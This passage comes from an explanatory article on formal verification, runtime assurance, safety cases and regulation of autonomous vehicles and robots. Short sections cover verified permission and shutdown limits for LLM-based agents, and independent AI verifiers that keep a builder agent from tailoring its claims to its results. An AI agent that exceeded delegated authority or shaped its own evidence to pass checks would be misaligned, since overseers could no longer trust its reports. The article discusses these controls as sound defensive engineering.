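Ishii's model of this component allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits, rather than representing its code in full, so the proof covers every controller that respects those limits. Using KeYmaera X, a successor to KeYmaera, Ishii proved that the car stays within a narrow band around the arc to its waypoint and has an acceptable speed if it reaches the waypoint. A second proof shows that, as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of commands will bring it there.

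Ishii then had Autoware drive 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and a more realistic one called AWSIM. A program divided the recorded drives into thousands of short stretches, each ending at a waypoint. It checked whether each stretch met the model's starting conditions and whether every command stayed within its limits. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

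| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Stayed within the limits and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Stayed within the limits but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a limit but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a limit and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Every stretch that satisfied all the conditions reached its waypoint, at this tolerance and every other that Ishii tried. This experimental evidence goes beyond the proof, which shows that suitable commands exist but not that Autoware will choose them. About 16% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM did not meet the conditions, so the proof does not apply to them. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance to 0.05 m, the share of stretches in AWSIM that passed every check and reached the waypoint fell to 43.7%. Ishii concludes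 that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m.

These figures leave out 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM, where planning or control failures left no log to analyse. Some other AWSIM drives ended early for reasons Ishii could not determine. The study did not cover collisions or use a real car. Ishii ran the checks after each drive, although they are fast enough to run during one.

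### Handing control to a simpler controller

A monitor can switch controllers as well as raise an alarm. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller drives the vehicle until the monitor detects that this controller is no longer reliable, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller can be less capable than the complex one, because it only has to keep the vehicle safe or make it safe again.

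The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can provably recover. The monitor checks only at intervals, so it must switch if anything the complex controller might do before the next check could take the vehicle outside that region.

The formula for the ground robot is a rule of this kind. Full braking is the simple controller, the first two terms mark the edge of the recovery region, and the last term allows for the wait until the next check. The robot needs more clearance if it checks less often. With stationary obstacles, the robot in the earlier example needs 0.60 m if it checks every 0.05 s and 1.75 m if it checks every 0.5 s. When there is no convenient formula, software can calculate where the vehicle might go next, but it has to finish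 in time to switch to the simple controller.

Switching too early or too often also causes problems. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the certified recovery region limits the complex controller's freedom. If the proof covers only half of the states from which the vehicle could recover, the simple controller will often take over unnecessarily. Safety filters, which correct the complex controller's commands instead of replacing it, can cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth). A Simplex system can also chatter if it returns control to the complex controller as soon as the danger has passed, so a developer might require a larger safety margin before control is returned.

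To give the complex controller more freedom, Jäger and colleagues provide several simple controllers and calculate the recovery region during operation from the current context. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks concern immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. Its framework also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. The fallback used when a check fails may itself be a hazard. A robotaxi that stops can block a fire engine, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

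### Agents built on language models

Developers can also put verified limits around software agents that use large language models to plan and carry out tasks. Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, note that model checking needs an explicit model of the system, which these agents lack. No existing method can prove that an agent's open-ended reasoning will lead to good decisions. But the software that grants permissions and starts or stops the agent can follow definite rules, so developers can verify it.

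Sharma and Shah (2026) propose such rules in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. For example, an agent that delegates a task may not pass on more authority than it has, and every delegation expires and can be revoked. The paper describes an architecture, not a verified system, but a model checker could show that no chain of delegations gives an agent access that the original user lacked, or that an agent cannot use a tool after being shut down. The proof would hold whatever the language model requested, much as the ground-robot proof holds whichever way obstacles move. It would not show that a permitted action was a good one. An agent with permission to edit a configuration file could still enter the wrong setting.

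## Building proofs into an assurance case

A proof about a decision program, a neural network or a braking rule supports a claim about one part of a system. A regulator has to judge a broader claim, such as that a robot is acceptably safe to use in a particular place. Developers connect the two claims with an assurance case, called a safety case when the broader claim is about safety.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

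An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test report or a proof. The argument explains why the smaller claims together support the larger one. Context defines the terms in the claims, such as which software version and site the case covers. An assumption is a statement the case relies on without providing evidence for it.

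Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998, claims are "goals" in rectangles, steps of argument are "strategies" in parallelograms, and pieces of evidence are "solutions" in circles. An alternative notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical GSN example. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The two goals below it are that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard, and that they developed the software with rigour suited to those hazards. The argument includes the explicit assumption that "All hazards have been identified". That assumption is doubtful on public roads, but reviewers can at least see it in the diagram and challenge it.

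### A case for an inspection robot

Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines. GPS does not work there, and a drone that loses its radio signal has to retrace its path and land by itself. The hazards included flying too close to surfaces, hitting equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion.

In an invented case for a similar robot, the top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for inspecting the mine's east tunnels while nobody is in them. The context specifies the tunnels, the robot's hardware and its software version. The case assumes that the hazard analysis found every serious hazard, and it addresses each hazard separately. For one hazard, the claim is that losing the radio signal will not lead to a collision.

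The engineers model-check the decision software against this formula:

$$\Box(\text{signalLost} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\,\text{returnHome})$$

At every moment, if the signal is lost, the software must order a return home within two seconds. Suppose the check passes. The result supports the claim that the model satisfies the formula, but the engineers need five more claims to conclude that there will be no collision:

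| Claim | How it could be false | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | Someone has closed a door on the route home | Hazard analysis, review by mine staff |
| The model is faithful | The real radio sometimes freezes without reporting a lost signal | Comparison of the model with recorded flights |
| The tool is sound | A bug in the model checker hides a violation | A second tool, trials on models with known faults |
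| The verified code is the code deployed | A technician installs an older version | Build records, a digital fingerprint of the installed file |
| The robot can carry out the order | Dust blinds its sensors on the way back | Flight tests, a proof about braking |

### Generating the evidence automatically

An assurance case goes out of date when the design changes, because its results still describe the old design. Yan and colleagues automated much of the work of replacing those results. Their method applies to software that engineers have modelled in RoboChart, a language for drawing robot software as state machines. Each diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, so verification tools can check it.

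One example is a robot that searches for dangerous gas and must drop a flag when it finds some. An engineer picks one of nine sentence templates and fills in the names of events from the model to write, for example, "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen." The "stop" event reports dangerous gas to the part of the software that controls movement. A program then turns the sentence into an assertion, a statement that a verification tool can check. The engineer has to know how the model is organised, but not the tool's language.

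The type of requirement determines the tool. FDR, a model checker, handles deadlines, deadlocks (states in which the software can do nothing more) and the order of events. PRISM handles probabilities and averages. Isabelle, a theorem prover, can check for deadlocks in models that FDR cannot handle, such as that of an underwater vehicle's safety monitor, which includes real-number parameters.

Each requirement has a label identifying the claim its result will support. When a check finishes, the software finds that claim and replaces the old evidence with the new result, pass or fail. After a design change, the engineers run the process again. If a check fails, they have to open the verification tool separately to find out why. The team still attached Isabelle's results by hand.

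Yan and colleagues tried the method on four robots, with 12 assertions in total. The largest model had only 25 states. The software generated the assertions and updated the assurance case in less than 0.7 seconds per robot, excluding the time taken to check the assertions. The generated assertions gave the same results as handwritten ones where earlier researchers had written them for the same models.

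The saving in human effort is less clear. The team estimates that filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes. This replaces 3 to 10 minutes of writing an assertion and 1 or 2 minutes of updating the case, so the first pass may save no time. The method should be worthwhile when the design changes but the requirements stay the same, or when nobody on a project can write assertions by hand.

### How a valid proof can mislead

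One of the four robots paints objects using high voltage, and a spark could ignite the paint in the air. One requirement is that the voltage setting shall be set to zero when the robot's 24-volt supply is switched off. Yan and colleagues used the same template for this requirement as for the gas detector. FDR checks only that the specification permits every event that happens. After the supply goes off, the specification permits the setting to go to zero or the "supply off" event to repeat. It does not require the setting ever to reach zero, so software that did nothing would pass.

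Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for a closely related template and plan to add stricter kinds of comparison. The published assertion for the voltage rule also seems to contain a mistake, because after the first correct response it continues with the specification of a different requirement. Someone has to read the specification to notice either problem.

The argument linking a proof to the top requirement can be faulty too. For a robot that carries mail between eight offices, the top requirement is that it delivers the mail, and the danger is that its battery runs out on the way. PRISM confirmed that the probability of running out at any given office was below 0.5. But a robot with a 12% chance of running out at each of the eight offices would also pass, despite a 96% chance of getting stranded somewhere. The other two requirements don't rule this out, because one sets a minimum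 for the average number of moves before the battery is empty, and the other requires only that there is some path on which the robot never gets stuck. The example was meant to demonstrate the tools, but a real case could easily contain the same mistake.

The best-known evidence on bugs in verified software comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Each had a machine-checked proof. The team found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results:

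| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. Most of the bugs were at the boundary, where the proof relied on network or disk behavior that the connecting code did not ensure. The corresponding assumption for the robot is that the model is faithful. Ordinary testing is well suited to checking that boundary, and the team's test kit for it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

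One of the two tool bugs caused the software to report a successful verification when the prover had crashed. Checking the same proof with independently written programs can partly address this problem. According to Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, disagreement between independent kernels (the small programs that check each step) exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This does not help if both kernels receive the wrong theorem.

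Even correct code depends on the software that runs it. *who watches the watchers* describes an overnight attack on a compression library written in Lean, which is also a programming language. Claude, an AI model, set up 16 programs that fed the library altered files about 106 million times in total. They found a memory error that a proof about the library's own code would not have covered, because the error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

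Compilers introduce a similar risk, because engineers often verify the source code while the machine runs a translation of it. One solution is to verify the compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about the machine code of a complete Linux program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Such a proof for the mine robot would greatly strengthen the claim about its deployed code, although someone would still have to check that the verified file was the one installed.

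### The objection that machines are not mathematics

Some philosophers and computer scientists, including James Fetzer in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), have argued that program verification rests on a confusion. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and whether it behaves as described is an empirical question. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee how a machine will perform.

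Fetzer's premise is right, and the debris-grasping arm that could not reach its specified force is an example. The usual reply is that the same is true of all engineering. A structural engineer's calculations describe an idealised bridge, but they are useful because other evidence shows that real steel behaves much like the steel in the equations. An assurance case combines evidence in the same way. The proof supports one claim, tests and measurements support the claim that the model is faithful, and the case treats neither as a guarantee. Fetzer's argument is still a good objection to the claim that a proof alone shows a robot is safe.

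De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had raised a different objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read the proof, discuss it and use the result, but that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. Gavran (2026) returns to the debate in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, as interest in verification is rising sharply, mainly because of AI coding.

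Proof checkers answer much of this second objection, since a computer can check proofs that people would find too tedious to read. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving, so people still have to read and discuss the specification.

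### Confidence, and whether to put a number on it

Reviewers assess a case by looking for reasons to doubt it, which specialists call defeaters. A defeater may show that a claim is false, that evidence is unreliable, or that reliable evidence doesn't support the claim. The frozen radio is a defeater for the mine robot's case. The developer can answer it with evidence, for example by adding a separate timer that detects silence, or record it as a remaining doubt.

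Some researchers want to go further and calculate confidence as a probability. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of the proof result and of each of the five claims in the table, and that the six together imply that losing the signal will not cause a collision. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is $0.95^6$, or about 74%. If all the doubts have a single cause, such as one engineer's misunderstanding of the radio, the chance could be as high as 95%. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the engineers can only say that it is at least $1 - 6 \times 0.05 = 70\%$.

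The calculation is useful for showing that several small doubts can add up to a large one, but it can also make a weaker case score higher. If the engineers delete the claim that the tool is sound, the independent estimate rises from 74% to 77%, although the case has become worse. The 95% figures are also opinions, because a model checker's verdict has no natural error rate and nobody has records of enough similar mines to estimate how often a hazard analysis is complete.

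In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway found that the proposed techniques could give implausible results and that their proponents had mostly supported them with illustrative examples instead of experiments. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, reject a single trust score for software that AI agents write because they see no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. They propose a report that lists each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and states what the checks left out. A regulator must still weigh this evidence to reach a yes-or-no decision, but the list shows what is being weighed. Numbers seem most defensible for lower-level claims about things engineers can count, such as how often a sensor fails.

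### What AI has done to the cost

Until recently, proving much about code took more labor than most developers could spare. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

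The two efforts proved different kinds of things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. Anthropic and its partner, Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs about every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantee covers 239 entry points and a model of one type of processor running Linux.

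This specification fits almost any program, so nobody had to work out what each of the 123 libraries was for. A robot's decision software needs its own specification, and its worst faults may not make the software crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A no-crash proof would not rule out a logic bug that made a drone ignore a lost signal and continue its inspection.

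Proofs can still find faults that a capable AI model misses when it reads the code. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers report that their verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining work goes into deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They have an interest in saying this because they work for a company that sells verification services, but the faults described above also support their claim. The label "formally verified" also becomes less informative. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people use it to mean many different things. For a robot, it could mean that the software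 never misuses memory or that the robot always returns home when it should.

### Who should review the specification

If the same AI agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose the agent takes "signal lost" to mean that the radio has switched off. It will write both the code and the specification for a switched-off radio, and the proof will pass the checker because the two agree.

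Sion and April argue that whoever builds the software should therefore never be the only source of evidence about it. They adapt three kinds of independence from existing standards for critical software:

- The verifier does not see the builder's reasoning or tests before forming its own reading of the specification.
- The builder's process does not control when the verifier starts or stops.
- The verifier gains nothing from the builder's success.

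They also want a person to approve, before any code exists, a list of what must be demonstrated. This prevents the builder from adjusting the claims to suit the result. The list grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, so it is feasible for people to read.

One study planted 46 faults in three small software services. An AI verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification, although it occasionally treated correct behaviour as wrong. Using a model from a different company did not improve detection. The study concerned tests, not proofs, and three services are too few to settle whether different models miss the same faults. The results suggest that separating the verifier from the builder's reasoning is worth doing even when both use the same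 model.

An outside reviewer of a proof has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and everything the proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation published such a review for SP1, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The review explains what the theorems establish and lists the axioms, which are statements that the proof checker Lean accepts without proof. An unjustified axiom can make a false theorem provable, and Lean will not detect the error. SP1's developers had already named several assumptions, including that Lean's kernel is correct, that they translated the processor's official specification accurately, and that memory behaves consistently.

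One reviewer is unlikely to be enough for the mine robot. A verification expert can tell whether the formula correctly expresses "within two seconds" and whether the model leaves out the frozen radio. The mine's staff are better placed to judge whether flying home is the right response, since they know which doors close during a shift. Neither should report to the manager who needs the robot in service by a deadline.

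## What regulators ask for and where a proof counts

Whether a formal proof helps a developer get approval depends on the sector. Railway and aviation standards name formal methods and set out what they can contribute. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles do not mention proof, although it could be used to show that a vehicle meets several of their requirements. Many standards also predate the problem of assuring autonomous systems. A 2020 survey by Fisher and colleagues found that most of the standards it covered had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

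### Railway signalling

The rail industry accepted formal proof early. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, gives safety functions an integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk they must control. For levels 3 and 4, its 2011 edition lists formal methods for writing specifications and formal proof for verification as "highly recommended". The standard also accepts combinations of other techniques, so a proof counts towards compliance but is not compulsory. CENELEC, the responsible standards body, published a successor, EN 50716, in 2023.

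The best-known example is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract description of what the software must do and add detail in steps until they can translate it into code. At each step, they prove that the new version satisfies the previous one. Matra produced about 86,000 lines of code and almost 28,000 proofs. Because of these proofs, it could drop unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, but it still tested the complete system.

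Several features of railways made this possible. An interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements, deals with a finite number of points, signals and track sections, and each section is either occupied or clear. The railway controls access to the track, so the software doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. If something fails, stopping the trains is usually safe. Signalling engineers had agreed on the main requirements, such as not allowing two trains in the same section at once, long before anyone wrote them in logic. RATP, which runs the Métro, employed engineers who could assess the proofs.

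Road regulators can copy only some of this. A city street has nothing as simple as an occupied track section, and stopping there is not always safe. But regulators could agree on standard requirements in advance and employ people who can assess a proof.

### Airborne software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, normally has developers review their requirements, design and code, then test the compiled program. In 2011, RTCA published a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets an applicant replace much of this work:

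| Usual activity | Formal alternative | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing requirements, design and source code | Proof that each level is consistent and satisfies the level above | The notation has an exact mathematical meaning |
| Testing compiled code against detailed requirements | Proof that the code satisfies them | If the proof is about source code, evidence that the compiler preserved the property |
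| Measuring how much of the code the tests ran | Analysis that covers every requirement completely | Evidence that the requirements are complete and the code has no unintended data flows or leftover parts |

The applicant has to justify every assumption and show that the analysis method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Some tests on the real computer are still required, because a proof about software can't show that the software works with the hardware. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, under the previous version of the standard.

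This scheme works less well for neural networks. Under DO-178C, developers should trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a network that way. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them, and left more independent systems for later. The guidance includes formal methods as one possible way to show that a network's output is stable. EASA had studied this use of formal methods with Collins Aerospace in 2023, using a network that estimates a component's remaining life. The agency began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

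The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes networks that developers train and then freeze from those that keep learning in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so unlike DO-333, it does not list activities that a proof can replace.

### Nuclear sites

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and largely leaves operators to choose how to meet them. Where safety depends on software, it expects both evidence that the developers followed good practice and independent checks of the finished product. Formal analysis can be part of those checks. For Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, analysts used a tool called MALPAS to compare the code of the reactor protection system with its specification.

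In 2021, Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and others, including ONR staff, published *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments*. One of the principles is that autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible. The paper's advice has no legal force, but it could still influence a design. Under this principle, a developer would need a good reason to use a neural network for a job that explicit rules could do. The principle sets no minimum level of transparency or verifiability, so it doesn't settle whether a robot should operate at all if nobody can verify the only component that works.

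### Four approaches to driverless vehicles

Road regulators have chosen different mixtures of evidence:

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Tests | Audit and safety case | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Set scenarios on track and road | Audit of safety management, assessment of a documented safety concept | Compulsory |
| UN regulations on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Compulsory, with less reliance on fixed pass marks | Both compulsory | Compulsory |
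| UK Statement of Safety Principles | Draft | Details unsettled | Details unsettled | Planned |
| US federal requirements | In preparation | Planned, with objective standards | Possible topics for voluntary guidance | Crash reporting already compulsory |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, drive between fixed points, or park themselves. A national authority has to approve the driving system. The authority tests the vehicle in traffic, injects faults, assesses the manufacturer's argument that the design is safe, and audits the company's safety management. Manufacturers may use simulation, but the authority can't base its approval on simulation alone.

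The vehicle must not increase risk compared with a human-driven vehicle doing a comparable job. As a rough guide, the Commission suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer could not demonstrate this by driving before launch. It would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the reasoning that Wachenfeld and Winner applied to motorways. That is more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles, so the manufacturer has to support the figure with other evidence.

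### Where a proof would fit in the EU rules

Some of the EU's scenarios have exact numbers. If another vehicle cuts in, the driverless vehicle has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold. The regulation's parameters and worked values correspond to this formula:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is how much faster the driverless vehicle is going, $\beta$ is its maximum braking deceleration, $\rho$ is the delay before it starts to brake, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term covers braking at full force. The last term is halved because the brakes are already slowing the vehicle while their force builds up.

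For a car going 40 km/h faster than the vehicle that cuts in, with $\beta = 6$ m/s², $\rho = 0.1$ s and $\tau = 0.3$ s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 13 m. A bus with standing passengers brakes more gently, so its threshold is 2.47 seconds, or about 27 m. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

An engineer could use this threshold in a theorem prover, much as Mitsch and colleagues did with their clearance rule for ground robots. Doing so would expose a problem with icy roads. The thresholds apply in all environmental conditions, but a car on ice might brake at only 2 m/s² and would then need about three seconds, instead of 1.18, to avoid the collision by braking. The manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads from the operational design domain or find another way to avoid the crash.

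Other requirements concern discrete decisions, which suit model checking. A vehicle that people can also drive may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill:

$$\Box(\text{modeChange} \Rightarrow \text{speed} = 0)$$

After a safety stop, the vehicle may drive off only when its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause has gone.

If an accident will unavoidably put someone's life at risk, the system must not weigh people's lives according to their personal characteristics. This requirement would be almost impossible to establish by testing. If explicit software makes the choice, an engineer could prove that changing a person's recorded age or sex never changes the decision. A network that steers directly from camera images would be much harder to check, because age and sex affect the pixels.

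A manufacturer could use such proofs under the regulation. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions and explain how it established that the software's logic was right. But the authority would decide whether a proof was good enough.

Simulation has a much clearer status than formal proof. One part of the regulation covers when an authority should trust a simulator, including how accurate it is, where its data came from and whether its users have the right training. There is no comparable list for theorem provers. ISO 26262 gives some indirect support by recommending formal verification of individual software units at the two most demanding of its four safety levels, but it recommends inspection and less rigorous "semi-formal" methods more strongly.

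The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. Manufacturers can now get approval for unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, assumes in its planning that future EU rules for unlimited production will still cover specific uses and limited areas.

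### The UN's safety-case approach

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules that cover a broader range of automated driving. Manufacturers must have audited safety management, credible tests and continuous monitoring after deployment (UN News, 2026). The forum put identical requirements into two international agreements. One, from 1958, lets manufacturers sell a vehicle approved in one participating country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement but took part in the parallel process. An official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

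The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case, which the relevant authority reviews, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

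This suits formal proof better than a fixed list of tests does, because a proof can be part of a safety case. Its weight will depend partly on guidance that officials were still drafting in 2026. One proposed edit, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison with a human driver and would not favor any method.

One permitted method would be to compare the vehicle with a reference driver. If the manufacturer described that driver mathematically, it could try to prove that its vehicle avoids every collision the reference driver would avoid in a defined set of situations. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the modelled driver was competent and careful, because a model that reacted too slowly would set a standard that a dangerous vehicle could easily meet.

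### British principles and American tests

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The 2026 draft covers traffic rules, vehicle control, hazards, weather, predictable behaviour, operating limits and the protection of vulnerable road users. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. ITS UK represents the transport technology industry, whose members benefit from knowing exactly what they must submit. Formal verification also depends on clear definitions, because nobody can prove that a vehicle behaves "predictably" without a precise definition of the term.

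The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, is planning a more test-based approach. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. The agency aims to finish before President Trump's current term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. The tests might cover situations in which autonomous vehicles have recently failed. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

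Objective tests protect manufacturers from arbitrary decisions and let the agency check a vehicle without seeing its software, but a developer can tune a vehicle to pass known tests. A proof covering every position of a school bus would be more informative than a dozen trials, but it would earn no extra credit under a rule that counted only the trials. It might count under voluntary guidance, on which NHTSA also asked for comments on 31 July. The possible chapters listed on GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases and verification. The comment period runs until July 2027.

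### A laboratory on public roads

Under the EU and UN rules, some of the evidence comes only after vehicles are in service. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why algorithms can be opaque: company secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine learning. Eriksson adds a fourth, that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment, so laboratory inspection cannot reveal it.

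Eriksson finds that the EU regulation responds by restricting where vehicles can operate, testing how the whole system behaves instead of how each part works, and extending testing into ordinary use. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

The regulation's text supports much of this description. For example, a manufacturer that departs from the standard scenario parameters has to support its own assumptions with data from vehicles in service. An authority that approves a vehicle accepts the remaining risk for its entry into service, while the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

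The main argument for this approach is that waiting would not remove the uncertainty either. A company can't drive billions of kilometres before launch, and a private track can't reproduce everything that happens on public roads. Delay could also lead to avoidable deaths if the vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury record suggests some are. Rules that focus on outcomes can also accommodate new designs. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praises the UN rules for being technology-neutral and preventing a patchwork of national approaches. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) also welcomes them, but as the start of an evolving framework, not as final validation of the technology.

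These arguments justify some learning on public roads, but they don't resolve Eriksson's concern about the public's role. Pedestrians can't refuse to meet a robotaxi the way a volunteer can refuse to join a drug trial, which is a reason to settle as much as possible beforehand. Whether a vehicle can change modes while moving depends on its software, so a developer can check this without exposing anyone to risk. Road experience is better reserved for what can't be learned elsewhere, such as how often people step out from behind a bus.

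### When the software changes

An approval applies to a particular design, but manufacturers update driving software often. The EU rules require them to comply with a separate UN regulation on updates, No. 156, under which they must assess whether each update affects an approved system. If it does, they must go back to the authority. An identification number links the software to its approval, and this number must change when an update alters a function that the regulation covers. The manufacturer's certificate for safety management lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

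Formal verification has an advantage over test driving when software is updated. A developer can rerun a model checker on the new code, but would strictly speaking have to repeat all of the fleet's test driving. The model checker's result is useful only if the developer also checks that the old specification and assumptions still apply. An update that lets a robotaxi use motorways could pass every old check and still need new ones.

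Systems that keep learning in service fit the scheme poorly, because a version number is of little use if the software's behaviour changes a little every day. Two cars with the same number could come to behave differently. A manufacturer could avoid this by collecting data from the fleet, retraining the network centrally and releasing it as a new version. The EU regulation does not forbid learning in service, but it requires the manufacturer to document how a continuously learning algorithm processes data.

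### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis and colleagues would make revision a normal part of approval. Their proposal for dynamic certification, under which regulators keep revising the approved uses and settings, has three stages of testing:

- In early-phase testing, developers work in a laboratory and build a formal model of the system, its settings, what counts as success, and the variations it should tolerate.
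- In transitional testing, they put the system into real but controlled surroundings and deliberately look for conditions in which it fails.
- In confirmatory testing, the system works in its approved settings under close monitoring, which its overseers can gradually relax.

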